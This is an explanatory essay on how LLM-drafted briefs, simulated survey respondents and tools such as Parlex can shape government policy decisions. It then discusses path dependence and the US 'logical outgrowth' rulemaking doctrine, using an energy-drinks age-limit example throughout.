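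The models also exaggerated the differences between groups. Political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' real confidence in banks, but up to about 67% in the simulated answers. Larger models were no better. When Chen and colleagues used the simulations to choose which group to target, the choice was wrong in 50% to 72% of cases. A health ministry that did the same could aim its campaign at the wrong group of teenagers.

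People who belong to several groups are even harder to simulate. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (Rennard and Xypolopoulos, 2026) tested eight models on subgroups in 15 rounds of American polling. When the prompt described two characteristics, one of them alone explained the simulated answers better than both combined in 75% to 82% of subgroups. The models tended to ignore race and religion, which were the strongest influences on real opinions. A simulated young Muslim might therefore answer like any other young person.

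*Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) found a more extreme version of this. Changing the whole demographic description moved the model's answers by less than 2% of their error. If an answer was 20 points out, describing a completely different person would shift it by less than half a point. This is hard to reconcile with Chen and colleagues' finding that models give too much weight to identity, but the two studies used different models, prompts and measures. Either way, a department can't rely on simulated differences between groups without comparing them with a real survey.

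This is a problem because surveys also reach small minorities least often, which is why simulating them is tempting. Even *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), which proposes a method to make simulated respondents more varied and reliable, warns against using them in place of real people, particularly for groups under-represented in the training data.

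### Parlex and parliamentary opposition

British officials can use Parlex, a tool built by the Incubator for AI, to gauge how parliament would react to a bill. According to the Institute for Government, it helps the teams in charge of bills plan each bill's passage.

According to DSIT's official record, *Parlex*, the software adds new parliamentary material every day to a store that contains debates since 2020 and written questions since 2014. When an official searches for energy drinks, Parlex finds the passages closest in meaning, much as Redbox did with uploaded papers. GPT-4o can then summarise them, with citations and details such as each member's party and constituency.

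None of these steps counts likely votes or calculates the chance that a bill will pass. Yet the Incubator for AI's *Forecasting parliamentary reaction through past debate analysis* presents Parlex as "determining whether a policy will be well-received or face significant opposition", and Holyrood's *UK Government to use AI to predict MP response to policy* described it similarly. In *Government*, a later written answer to parliament, the minister Murray (2025) denied that Parlex involved "a novel forecasting system", and DSIT stated in its December 2025 record that the tool is "not intended to predict the outcome of bills, policies, or elections".

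The modest description fits Parlex better, but officials will still draw predictions from it. In an early demonstration on the Renters' Rights Bill, users could see which members had spoken on the topic and read a summary of their views, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide. To make a forecast from this, an official has to assume that those members haven't changed their minds and that members who haven't spoken hold similar views. If 30 of the 650 members of the House of Commons had mentioned energy drinks, Parlex would have nothing on the subject from the other 620, many of whom would vote as their party told them.

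In interviews, three users took one to three minutes to research a member with Parlex and guessed that it would have taken 30 to 60 minutes without it. These times do not show whether the users judged the member's views correctly. DSIT was still evaluating the tool when it published the record. DSIT could test the forecasts by asking bill teams to write down the opposition they expect and comparing their answers with the eventual votes.

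The Incubator for AI reports that Parlex reached the Cabinet Office and the prime minister's office in November 2025 and has more than 700 active users. The Incubator also says that Parlex helps officials "refine policy before it is introduced". But if a team drops a proposed age limit because Parlex found a dozen hostile speeches, the team has removed an option before the minister sees it.

### Government uses and proposals

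Governments have used tax and benefit models for years, and legislatures are building their own. France's National Assembly has created tools that use open data to model the fiscal and social effects of bills, according to PSA Parliaments, an academic network.

It's much harder to tell whether governments use simulated members of the public. Chen and colleagues write that policy analysts already use them to gauge reactions. But the OECD says most uses of AI in evaluating policy are still experimental, and lists simulating alternatives under "untapped potential". Some of what is called simulation is also quite different. Medaglia's examples include a British project that used AI to produce pictures for policy workshops and a study in which an LLM wrote scenarios about the effects of the EU's AI Act. These can help people think of consequences, but they don't estimate how likely the consequences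 are.

Informal use would be almost invisible, because any official with a chatbot can ask it how shopkeepers would react to an age limit and put the answer in a brief as a "likely concern".

### Many cheap tests

The best argument for these models is that they let officials compare far more options. Three age limits, four definitions of an energy drink and five levels of fine make 60 possible policies. No ministry will run 60 trials, but it could get 60 forecasts in an afternoon, then test the best three on real people. Even if the forecasts are less accurate than trials, they are useful here as long as they are better than what officials would otherwise use, which is often their own guess.

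The danger is that the ministry stops after the forecasts. A survey of 10,000 simulated people has a margin of error of about one percentage point if officials calculate it in the usual way, but that figure covers only the random variation between answers. If the model overstates the policy's effect by nine points, adding another 90,000 simulated people will shrink the margin of error and make the survey look more precise, but it won't correct the nine-point error.

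*We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) argues that governments shouldn't simulate a population without its participation, or treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral technical results. If participation meant consulting teenagers and shopkeepers about every run, the ministry couldn't produce 60 forecasts in an afternoon, but it could reasonably involve them once it had a shortlist. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025), a study of emergency planning, reached the more optimistic conclusion that simulations can usefully complement existing tools if developers design them around how the institution works.

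The health ministry could also test its model on a policy whose results officials already know. If shops' voluntary code cut sales to under-16s by 4%, officials could describe the code to the model as a new proposal and compare its prediction with that figure. They would have to make sure the result wasn't in the training data, and one success wouldn't prove much. But if the model predicted a 20% fall, they'd have a good reason to keep its estimate for the age limit out of the brief.

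## How a summary or draft shapes the choice

A minister who reads the energy-drinks brief is free to reject its recommendation, ask for more options or ignore the whole thing. But the brief may be most of what the minister knows about the proposal, so it can influence the choice in at least four ways:

- Selection: the brief includes some facts and options and leaves out others.
- Order and wording: the same facts can look better or worse depending on their presentation.
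- Anchoring: people's judgements tend to stay close to the first figure or recommendation they see.
- Automation bias: people may accept a machine's output without enough checking, or miss what it omits.

Selection, wording and anchoring affect the choice just as much when a person writes the brief. Automation bias is specific to advice from machines, and a large experiment with civil servants did not find it.

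### Selection

A brief has room for only a few options. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI chatbots influence governments* points out that when an official asks a chatbot to summarise a policy area, the chatbot's output determines what the official sees, what is left out and what looks like "consensus". That output depends on how the developer trained the model and how the official phrased the question, and the official may not realise how much either matters.

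*AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Leam, 2026) describes a test in which Turobov and Coyle analysed 63 United Nations documents on AI in four ways, including close reading by five experts and a script that sent each document to a GPT model. The script handled each document separately, so it produced 57 overlapping themes. Turobov and Coyle merged these into nine, using criteria they had written. Leam says that whoever writes those criteria "decides which themes exist".

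All four methods found the same core areas, such as human rights and security, so the choice of method probably matters more for smaller themes. The experts noticed unstated assumptions and relationships that the models missed, though the test used a model from 2024.

Some arithmetic shows how much a shortlist can matter. Suppose an LLM lists 20 possible policies on energy drinks and cuts them to four. The minister never sees the full list, but would have a definite order of preference if they did. If the cut ignores the minister's values, it is like drawing four options at random:

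- chance that the minister's favourite survives = 4 ÷ 20 = 20%
- average rank of the best survivor = (20 + 1) ÷ (4 + 1) = 4.2

The second formula works because four random picks split the ranking into five gaps of the same average size. So on average, the best option in the brief is roughly the minister's fourth choice of all the options. In 28% of cases, the brief includes none of the minister's top five. The minister can study all four options carefully, choose the best and give good reasons for it, without learning that a better one existed.

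Most officials have some idea of what their minister wants. Suppose an official first discards the options the minister would like least, and the LLM then picks four of the rest at random.

| Options the official discards first | Options left | Chance the favourite survives | Average rank of the best survivor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20% | 4.2 |
| Bottom 5 | 15 | 27% | 3.2 |
| Bottom 10 | 10 | 40% | 2.2 |
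| Bottom 15 | 5 | 80% | 1.2 |

Even an official who can reliably identify the worse half of the list will leave the minister's favourite off the shortlist more often than not. Lengthening the shortlist helps about as much as being able to identify the worse half. If the official knows nothing about the minister's values but asks for eight options instead of four, the favourite makes the shortlist 40% of the time, and the best option on it averages 2.3 in the minister's ranking.

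The cut can also be biased against what the minister wants. LLMs tend to favour standard answers, so a minister who wants something radical may never see the options they would have liked most. If the cut always removes the minister's top five options and is otherwise random, the best remaining option is, on average, number 8.2 in the minister's ranking.

These figures make selection look worse than it often is. Sensible selection removes unlawful and unworkable options, which the minister would probably have rejected anyway. The ranks also don't show how much the minister loses. If the minister's top five options are all versions of an age limit, the fourth choice may be almost as good as the first.

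One way to improve the selection is to tell the model what the minister cares about. RAND's *Could AI Help Improve How Public Policy Is Made?* (2025) describes a small project of this kind by the American research organisation. Its researchers sought recommendations that would satisfy several policy objectives instead of looking for a single right answer, and they took account of limited resources and the needs of particular groups. Somebody still has to choose the objectives, but an official can show the list to the minister and ask whether it is right.

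### Order and wording

Tversky and Kahneman (1981) reported the classic experiment on wording in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One programme had a certain result, and the other was a gamble with the same average result. When students read that the certain programme would save 200 people, 72% chose it. When they read that 400 people would die under it, only 22% did, although the two descriptions mean the same thing.

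A brief on energy drinks involves many similar choices. "Nine in ten shops already refuse to sell to children" makes the voluntary code look like a success, while "one in ten shops still sells to children" makes it look like a failure. An official who asks an LLM for a summary will usually see only one of these wordings.

An LLM's wording can also change the opinions of the person writing with it. Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, had 1,506 people write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others used a GPT-3 writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. The assistant shifted the opinions people expressed in their posts towards that side, and a survey afterwards found the same shift in their own views.

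*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar effect in two experiments with 2,582 people. Most participants didn't notice the bias in the suggestions. Suggestions that appeared as people typed moved their opinions more than reading similar arguments did, so taking part in the writing seems to matter.

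These findings may not apply to government. The researchers biased the assistants on purpose, and a commercial model may not lean strongly either way on energy drinks. The participants had nothing at stake, and the surveys came straight after the writing, so the change may not have lasted. Officials who draft for a living may also be better at keeping their own opinions separate from the text.

Still, the experiments suggest a problem for the reasons test. An official who drafts the case for an age limit with an LLM may come to believe it, and can then sincerely explain the reasons to the minister as their own, even if they came from the model's suggestions.

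### Hidden trade-offs

A recommendation has to put some aims above others. Suppose officials score two options out of ten. The age limit gets 8 for children's health, 3 for parents' freedom and 4 for its effect on small shops. The voluntary code gets 4, 8 and 8. The better option depends on how much weight each aim gets:

| Weights (health / freedom / shops) | Age limit | Voluntary code |
|---|---|---|
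| 60% / 20% / 20% | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| 40% / 30% / 30% | 5.3 | 6.4 |

Both sets of weights are reasonable, and choosing between them is a political judgement. But a brief may omit the weights and include only a sentence such as "An age limit strikes the best balance between health and the burden on business". That sentence fits the top row, and the minister cannot tell from it that the other row exists.

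The Institute for Government worries that a model's recommendation may rank some political principles above others without anyone noticing. Senior officials and ministers normally question policy staff about how they reached a recommendation, partly to check the work and partly to bring out the trade-offs. If the official took the recommendation from a model and never asked which principles it put first, the questioning may not uncover that ranking.

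The think tank notes that people's work has biases too, and considers checking a model's draft similar to checking a colleague's, so it doesn't conclude that officials should avoid LLM drafts. The comparison is fair for factual errors but weaker for trade-offs, because a colleague can usually explain what they were trying to achieve, while an LLM's explanation may have little to do with how it arrived at the draft.

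A number can change how much weight people give each factor in a decision, even if nobody recommends a choice. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) had 2,140 members of the public take part in an online simulation of two government decisions: whether to release defendants before trial, and whether to approve loans for home improvements. Some saw an algorithm's estimate of the risk, which led them to give risk more weight in their decisions, in a way that could widen racial disparities.

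This is different from helping people judge the risk better. Suppose someone normally releases any defendant with less than a 30% chance of missing trial. A risk score might correct their estimate for one defendant from 35% to 25%, which should lead to release. But if seeing the score also makes them lower their limit to 20%, they will still detain the defendant. Their prediction has improved, but they now give less weight to the defendant's freedom without having been asked to.

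*Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, the summary of a NeurIPS conference talk, reports that people in related experiments on pretrial release and lending also became more averse to risk when they saw the scores. These were simulations, and an experienced judge or minister might react differently. But a brief could plausibly have the same effect if it forecasts 400 fewer hospital visits a year and has no figure for parents' freedom because nobody knows how to calculate one.

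### Anchoring

Tversky and Kahneman also ran the best-known experiment on anchoring, described in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of numbers, asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the result, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% for people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% for those who saw it stop at 65. A difference of 55 in a meaningless number moved the median estimate by 20 percentage points, or 36% of that difference.

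Suppose a draft regulation on energy drinks contains a fine for shops, and anchoring is as strong as it was in the wheel experiment. Changing the fine in the draft from £1,000 to £5,000 would then raise the fine ministers typically settle on by about £1,450. The real effect could be smaller, because ministers know more about fines than most people know about United Nations membership. It could also be larger, because a figure in an official document looks more credible than one from a wheel.

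It is sensible to stay close to the draft's figure if it is based on evidence about what deters shops. But an LLM can also insert a fine simply because similar laws contain one. As with the AI-written bills in Congress, the reader may be unable to tell whether anybody chose the number.

Recommendations can work in the same way. A minister who starts with a recommended age limit of 16 may spend the meeting on whether it should be 15 or 18, and never consider whether an age limit is a good idea.

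### Automation bias

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested whether people in the Netherlands trust an algorithm too much. Participants read a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. Automation bias would lead people to follow the algorithm more often than the expert. This did not happen in the first two studies, which had 605 and 904 participants, or in the third, which had 1,345 civil servants.

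The second study also found that people were more likely to go along with a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. The civil servants didn't show this pattern. But they took part soon after a scandal over childcare benefits, in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, and the researchers suspect that the scandal had made them more alert to bias. Civil servants elsewhere, or at another time, might respond differently.

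The experiment on automation bias found that people didn't trust the algorithm more than a human expert, but they could still have trusted both too much. Participants also saw the contradictory evidence, whereas an official who reads an AI summary may never see the study that contradicts it. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how often people miss what a summary leaves out.

Other research suggests that officials use advice selectively. *‘Just like I thought’* describes an experiment in which Dutch police officers used a realistic mock-up of a system that recommends where to patrol or act. They trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their own professional judgement, and explanations did not affect their trust. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) found that American judges in pretrial hearings cited risk scores selectively, to justify punitive decisions.

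So people with firm views may be fairly safe from a bad recommendation, but a good one is also less likely to correct them. This protection is probably weaker in policy work. A police officer can compare the system's output with years of experience, while an official who joined the energy-drinks team last week may form their first view of the subject from the model's output.

Combining people with AI also doesn't always lead to better decisions. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024) pooled results from 106 experiments. On average, people using AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were in tasks that involved making a decision. Results were more promising for tasks that involved creating something, such as text, but these supplied only about a tenth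 of the data.

If the same pattern held in government, AI would help more with writing the brief than with choosing an option. But the experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so they mostly predate today's LLMs. Most also scored people against a correct answer. There is no correct answer to whether children's health matters more than parents' freedom, so a policy decision can't be scored the same way.

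### Questions that nobody asked

Any fair criticism of AI-drafted advice has to compare it with how governments make policy without AI. *How AI can transform policymaking* (Gilbert, 2026) argues for using new tools and describes policymaking without them in bleak terms. Gilbert, a former head of the Incubator for AI, recalls "four blokes from the same school" making policy overnight in Downing Street over pizza and beer, ready to announce in the morning. When policies fail, she writes, it is almost always because nobody asked the questions that would have exposed their flaws.

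An LLM could help by listing objections in seconds, at any hour, without a junior adviser having to risk their career by raising them. Some of the objections will be wrong or obvious, but the list is useful if it includes even one that the group would otherwise have missed.

In one of Gilbert's examples, the Ministry of Justice told prison staff in England and Wales in 2022 to stop calling prisoners "residents", on the grounds that soft language damaged public confidence. Gilbert could find no polling on what the public wanted staff to call prisoners. She presumes the people responsible hadn't read 60 years of research on how labels affect offenders, though she admits no clean study shows that the word "resident" reduces reoffending. A model could probably have pointed them to that research within minutes.

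Her other example is less helpful to the case for AI. In 2014, the ministry launched a £3.7 billion reform that handed many probation cases to 21 private companies and paid them by results. Reoffending data took two years to arrive, and nobody could attribute the results to a particular company. The number of reoffences per reoffender rose by 22%, and ending the contracts early cost another £467 million. But the ministry had ignored people who raised these problems and gone ahead over the objections of probation staff. It could have ignored a list of problems from an LLM just as easily.

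The group in Downing Street could also ask a model for the best arguments for what they had already decided. The findings on police officers and judges suggest this is a real risk. A model is more likely to help if somebody asks it for objections before the group settles on a policy, and the group then has to answer them.

Human advisers also select and frame evidence and options, sometimes on purpose. Henry Kissinger, the former US Secretary of State, joked in *White House Years* (1979) about officials who surround the option they want with two that no president would pick. In *Definitions, digital, and distance*, written for the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, a British anti-poverty charity, Freeguard describes a less deliberate kind of selection, in which policymakers tend to rely on the people and evidence that are easiest to reach. A model might broaden that range by finding research that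 officials didn't know about. But Freeguard also warns that many AI systems embed past data, assumptions and power relationships, so a model could just as easily favour the same people and evidence as before.

### Many departments, one model

A model's blind spots can affect every department that uses it, while a human adviser's affect the briefs that person works on. Suppose the health, education, business and finance ministries each shortlist four energy-drinks policies from the same 20. If each ministry chooses independently at random, the four lists will contain about 12 different options on average. If all four rely on the same model and it selects the same options each time, the lists will contain only four, and the chance that a particular option appears on none of them rises from 41% to 80%.

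Agreement between departments also becomes weaker evidence when they rely on the same model. Suppose each department has a 70% chance of correctly judging whether an age limit would work, and the minister starts with no view either way. If four departments reach the same conclusion independently, there is about a 97% chance that they are right. If all four repeat one model's conclusion, the chance is still 70%, but the minister sees four briefs that agree.

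In practice, the overlap would be somewhere in between. Departments give a model different documents and instructions, and officials edit what comes back. Human advisers aren't fully independent either, especially if they went to the same school. In the food-stamps test, four models often disagreed about a comment's main argument, so using different models would probably restore some of the variety. Officials can also use such disagreements to decide where to look more closely.

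In *The silent coup*, Dunn (2026) raises a related worry about who controls the models. Britain depends on models from the United States and China, and Dunn asked someone who had been closely involved in the government's use of AI whether those models might reflect their owners' politics. The person took the concern seriously, but one anonymous opinion doesn't show that any model has biased British policy. Still, if a developer changed how its model handled a political topic, briefs in many departments could shift in the same way at once, and officials wouldn't notice the change by comparing them.

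Dunn reports that the British government also used AI to analyse departments' bids for money in its 2025 Spending Review, and concludes that foreign software now "helps decide" how much the country spends on schools and hospitals. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the article doesn't show that the analysis changed any department's budget. But a shared model could do particular harm in a review like this. If departments draft their bids with the same model that the finance ministry uses to assess them, the ministry could easily overlook an assumption that the departments had also overlooked.

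When departments share a model, the government has the advantage of only having to find a fault once. If a team discovers that the model regularly leaves out the costs to small shops, it can warn every department the same day, which would be impossible for the separate habits of several thousand officials. But to find such faults, somebody has to compare briefs across departments and look for what they all leave out.

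## Why early framing is hard to reverse

Correcting the framing of a brief takes longer than correcting a wrong figure, because officials chose the evidence, options and consultation questions to fit that framing. The health ministry has treated energy drinks as a problem of what shops sell to children, so it is working on an age limit. It could have treated them as a problem of how much caffeine manufacturers add, and worked on a cap instead. Switching would take one conversation in the first week, but could take a year after the minister has announced an age limit.

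Social scientists call this path dependence, meaning that early steps make it harder to change course later. The theory comes mostly from economics, and economists disagree about how often path dependence does serious harm.

### Arthur's model of lock-in

The economist W. Brian Arthur explained how path dependence can arise among competing technologies. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), he imagines an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. If one side happens to get ahead, perhaps because a dog ran into the road, everyone has a reason to join it, and small incentives won't move individual drivers back to the other side.

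The economic historian Douglas Puffert, in *Path dependence*, gives a version of Arthur's main model with numbers. Half of the buyers prefer technology A and half prefer B. Each buyer starts out valuing their favourite at 10 and the other technology at 8, and every ten adoptions of a technology add 1 to its value for everyone. For a buyer who prefers B:

value of A = 8 + (adoptions of A ÷ 10)

value of B = 10 + (adoptions of B ÷ 10)

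Once technology A is more than 20 adoptions ahead of technology B, even buyers who prefer B choose A, so A's lead can only grow. Which technology wins depends on the order in which buyers happen to arrive.

The winner can also be the worse technology. In another of Arthur's examples, A is worth 10 at first and gains 1 with every ten adoptions, while B is worth 4 and gains 3. The first buyer chooses A, and so does everyone afterwards, because nobody benefits from being the first to choose B. After 90 adoptions, A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31. Arthur adds that ordinary taxes and subsidies may not be enough to reverse this outcome (*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, 1989).

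Arthur gave four reasons why an option can become more attractive as more people use it. All four could apply to the ministry's framing:

- Set-up costs: the ministry has paid for an evidence review on under-16s and would need another on caffeine content.
- Learning: its officials now know how shops check ages, but little about how manufacturers make the drinks.
- Coordination: the education ministry has planned school lessons around the age limit.
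- Expectations: shopkeepers think the limit is coming and have started training their staff.

### The Pólya urn

In *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, the political scientist Paul Pierson (2000) uses a simple game called a Pólya urn to show why early steps matter so much. The game starts with one red ball and one blue ball in a large urn. A player draws one at random, returns it with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full.

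Suppose the first ball is red. The urn now holds two red balls and one blue, so red's share is 2/3. On the next draw, there is a 2/3 chance of another red, which would make three of the four balls red, and a 1/3 chance of a blue, which would leave two of the four red:

expected share = (2/3 × 3/4) + (1/3 × 2/4) = 2/3

The expected share stays the same at every later draw too, so red's expected long-run share is 2/3.

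Red also has a 75% chance of ending with a majority. The urn behaves as if somebody had secretly picked a percentage between 0 and 100 at random, then used it as the chance of red on every draw. If the percentage is above 50, it averages 75, so the first ball is red 75% of the time, compared with only 25% of the time if it is below 50. The two cases were equally likely at the start, so after a red first draw there is a 75% chance that the percentage is above 50.

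An extra red ball matters much less when the urn is fuller.

| Balls before the extra red one | Red's expected long-run share | Red's chance of a majority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 red, 1 blue | 66.7% | 75% |
| 5 red, 5 blue | 54.5% | 62% |
| 50 red, 50 blue | 50.5% | 54% |

At the start, when the urn holds one ball of each colour, adding one red ball raises red's expected share from a half to two-thirds, but once it holds 50 of each, the same increase takes 50 more red balls.

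Policy work resembles the urn when each step makes another step in the same direction more likely. An official who searches for studies of under-16s finds papers about under-16s, and reading those papers leads to more questions about them. The other framing can disappear this way even if everyone involved is honest and open to changing their mind.

But officials can deliberately start again, whereas nobody can take balls out of the urn. Officials can also judge what they find, so one strong study on caffeine content could outweigh 50 notes about age checks. Policy is more rigid in one respect, because a minister usually has to choose one main approach, while the urn can settle at any mix of colours, such as 60% red. Pierson thinks models with only two stable outcomes are probably closer to many path-dependent processes in society.

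### Path dependence in politics

Pierson prefers the political scientist Margaret Levi's definition of "path dependence", that once a country has started down a track "the costs of reversal are very high". Some writers use the term more broadly to mean only that earlier events affect later ones, which is true of almost everything. Pierson argues that path-dependent processes, in the narrower sense, are especially common in politics and often harder to reverse there than in markets.

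One reason is the lack of competition. A firm with a bad product loses customers to its rivals, but no other health ministry can take over if the current one misunderstands energy drinks. It is also hard to tell when a policy has failed, because governments pursue several aims at once and the results take years to appear. Pierson adds that people facing this much complexity rely on "mental maps", accepting information that fits and filtering out what doesn't. Suppose a teenager falls ill after drinking one can of a very strong energy drink. An official who sees energy drinks as a problem of how they are sold may conclude that shops need stricter age checks, though the same story also supports limiting the drinks' strength.

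As evidence of persistence, Pierson cites Theda Skocpol's research on American voluntary associations that at some point enrolled more than 1% of the population (or half that for single-sex groups). Of the 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above that level for at least 50 years, and ten were still above it at least a century after their founding. But organisations can last because they remain useful, so their survival doesn't prove that members were stuck with them. They are also very different from the framing of a policy, which exists mostly in documents and people's heads.

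*Path dependence in historical sociology* (Mahoney, 2000) defines path dependence more strictly. Its three conditions, quoted in the Understanding Society blog post *Path dependency and contingency* (2012), are that early events matter most, that earlier conditions cannot explain those events, and that the process then tends to continue in the same direction. If the minister won an election by promising to stop shops selling energy drinks to children, the promise explains the framing, so Mahoney wouldn't call this path dependence, however hard the framing is to change.

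An LLM's answer can be the kind of accident that Mahoney's definition requires. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* notes that chance partly determines a model's answer, so the same question can produce a different answer at another time. An official who asks what to do about energy drinks might get an answer about shops on Monday and one about caffeine content on Tuesday. If the ministry builds on Monday's answer, chance could determine the direction of a year's work.

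Mahoney also describes sequences in which each event provokes the next. For example, the ministry announces an age limit, shopkeepers protest, and the minister defends the limit on television. The protest was meant to stop the policy, but the minister now finds it harder to back down.

### The case against costly lock-in

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis accept that the past affects the present but doubt that it often traps people in bad choices. They distinguish three degrees of path dependence in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*.

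| Degree | What happens | Energy-drinks example |
|---|---|---|
| First | An early choice persists but does no harm | An age limit works as well as a caffeine cap would have |
| Second | The choice turns out to be worse, but nobody could have known | Manufacturers respond with a new product that nobody foresaw |
| Third | A better choice was known and feasible, but people didn't make it | Officials know a cap would be worth the cost of switching, but keep the age limit |

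Only the third degree involves an avoidable mistake, and Liebowitz and Margolis argue that it is very hard to demonstrate. The best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard, which the economic historian Paul David described as an inferior layout that survived because typists had already learned it. According to Puffert, Liebowitz and Margolis showed that the experiments behind this claim were dubious. They cited studies that put the advantage of the rival Dvorak layout at 2% to 6% at most. Puffert replies that they never addressed David's explanation that QWERTY won because typing schools taught touch-typing on it first.

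Video recorders are a better example for the critics because the early leader lost. Beta had a two-year head start, but Liebowitz and Margolis (1998), in *Path Dependence*, report that buyers switched quickly to VHS because its tapes could record for longer.

The same reasoning can justify a ministry that appears stubborn. Suppose officials have spent 100 working days on the age limit. Finishing it would take another 20, while preparing a caffeine cap would take 90. They can't recover the 100 days whichever they choose, so the ministry should weigh only the extra 70 days that switching would take. If the cap's advantage over the age limit is worth less than those 70 days, the ministry should keep the age limit, even if it would have chosen the cap at the start.

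However, Liebowitz and Margolis's argument depends on people who can profit from correcting a mistake. An investor who spots a better technology can make money by buying and promoting it, but a junior official who spots a better framing may have nothing to gain by telling the minister that a year's work was misdirected. Pierson makes this objection about politics in general, and Liebowitz and Margolis partly concede it, saying that less is known outside markets and that they are "less sanguine" about areas where new law evolves from old law.

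Some evidence supports them even in law. They cite research by Bruce Kobayashi and Larry Ribstein on American states' statutes for limited liability companies, which found that the first version of a provision was not especially likely to become the standard one. Lawmakers could apparently see the early versions and choose something else. But a state can copy a better statute from its neighbour, while a ministry that never examined a caffeine cap has no equivalent to copy from.

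The critics are right that a framing can last without being a mistake, and Pierson is right that governments lack some of the ways markets correct mistakes. But we can't tell from either argument how often governments keep a framing they know to be worse.

### How a framing hardens

In the energy-drinks case, the framing might first appear in the terms of reference, which set out what a team should look into. After each later step, officials have more to redo if they change their minds.

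| Step | What the ministry has settled | What switching to a caffeine cap would take |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of reference | The team will look at sales to under-16s | A new paragraph and the minister's agreement |
| Evidence search | Studies of children who buy the drinks | A new search on the effects of different doses |
| Options | Age limits and a tighter voluntary code | A new list, with advice from food scientists |
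| Consultation questions | "Should the age limit be 16 or 18?" | New questions and time for new answers |
| Published proposal | A draft law on sales | A new draft, and perhaps a new legal procedure |
| Budgets | Money for shop inspectors | A new agreement with the finance ministry |
| Public commitments | A promise to parents | A public change of mind |

The team can follow its instructions at every step and still make the framing look better supported than it is. If 80% of respondents choose an age limit of 16 over one of 18, the minister may read this as strong public support, though nobody asked respondents whether they would prefer weaker drinks. The evidence review has the same gap, because the search was for studies of children.

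Up to the options stage, changing the framing mostly takes officials' time. After publication, it also affects people outside the ministry, such as shops that have bought age-checking equipment, inspectors who have started new jobs, and campaigners who have told their supporters they won. The public also enters the process late. Open Casebook's *Rulemaking (APA Section 553)*, a teaching text on American law, explains that rulemaking begins long before the agency publishes a proposal. This is one reason English courts expect public bodies to consult while a proposal is still at a formative stage.

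Real policies don't always follow this order. A minister might promise an age limit in a speech and ask for evidence afterwards, so that the hardest step to reverse comes first. In his essay for the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, Freeguard lists "a rush to answers before understanding the problem" among familiar complaints about policymaking. In such cases the framing is set before anyone opens an AI tool, and a better evidence search may only help officials defend it.

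### The US logical outgrowth doctrine

American law makes one step, the publication of a proposed rule, particularly hard to undo. The Administrative Procedure Act requires an agency to publish the proposal, invite comments and explain the final rule. The Department of Transportation's *Logical Outgrowth Under the Administrative Procedure Act* explains that the Act gives few further instructions, so courts developed a doctrine that balances agencies' freedom to respond to comments against the public's right to notice. Under this doctrine, the final rule may differ from the proposal but must be a "logical outgrowth" of it.

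The phrase "logical outgrowth" first appeared in a 1974 appeal court case, *South Terminal Corp. v. EPA*, according to the Department of Transportation (2024). The challengers argued that the final plan differed so much from the proposal that they had received no meaningful warning of it. The court held that an agency "may and should draw on the comments" when it writes the final rule. In 2007, the Supreme Court described the aim of the logical outgrowth test as "fair notice".

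The 2007 case shows how far a final rule can depart from the proposal. The Department of Labor had proposed to apply wage rules to many employees of home-care agencies, but the final rule exempted all of them. The Supreme Court accepted the change because anyone reading the proposal could have foreseen that the department might decide the other way.

Suppose a US agency proposes a ban on selling energy drinks to under-16s. It could probably raise the age to 18 in the final rule, or drop the ban, because readers knew that both the age and the ban were under discussion. Its legal position would be much weaker if it replaced the ban with a caffeine cap on drinks for everyone, because a company that sells only to adults would have had no reason to comment on the original proposal.

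A comment that challenges the framing can be harder to act on than one that suggests a different age limit. An agency persuaded by it may have to publish a new proposal, invite comments again and respond to the significant ones. A final rule also generally can't take effect until at least 30 days after publication (Bowers and Sheffner, *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules*). The agency can avoid some of this by including both an age limit and a caffeine cap in its first proposal, but only if someone has thought of both by then.

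A proposal can outlast the government that wrote it. In 2019, under President Trump, the Department of Labor proposed changes to a visa programme for farm workers. It sent a final version for publication in the last days of the administration, and the Biden administration withdrew it. In 2022 the department issued a new rule based on the 2019 proposal, according to the federal appeals court that heard the dispute (D.C. Circuit, 2025). In *NCAE v. DOL* (2024), an employers' group argued that this had deprived its members of notice and a chance to comment. The Biden administration may have liked much of the old proposal, but it also had a practical reason to build on it, since a new proposal would have required another round of comments.

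Agencies can still reopen a rule, but the law makes this slow. Amending or repealing a rule is also rulemaking, as the D.C. Circuit notes. The Department of Labor later reversed the home-care rule that the Supreme Court had upheld, according to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Express Delegation After Loper Bright*. In September 2025, the department listed the rules on domestic workers for another proposal.

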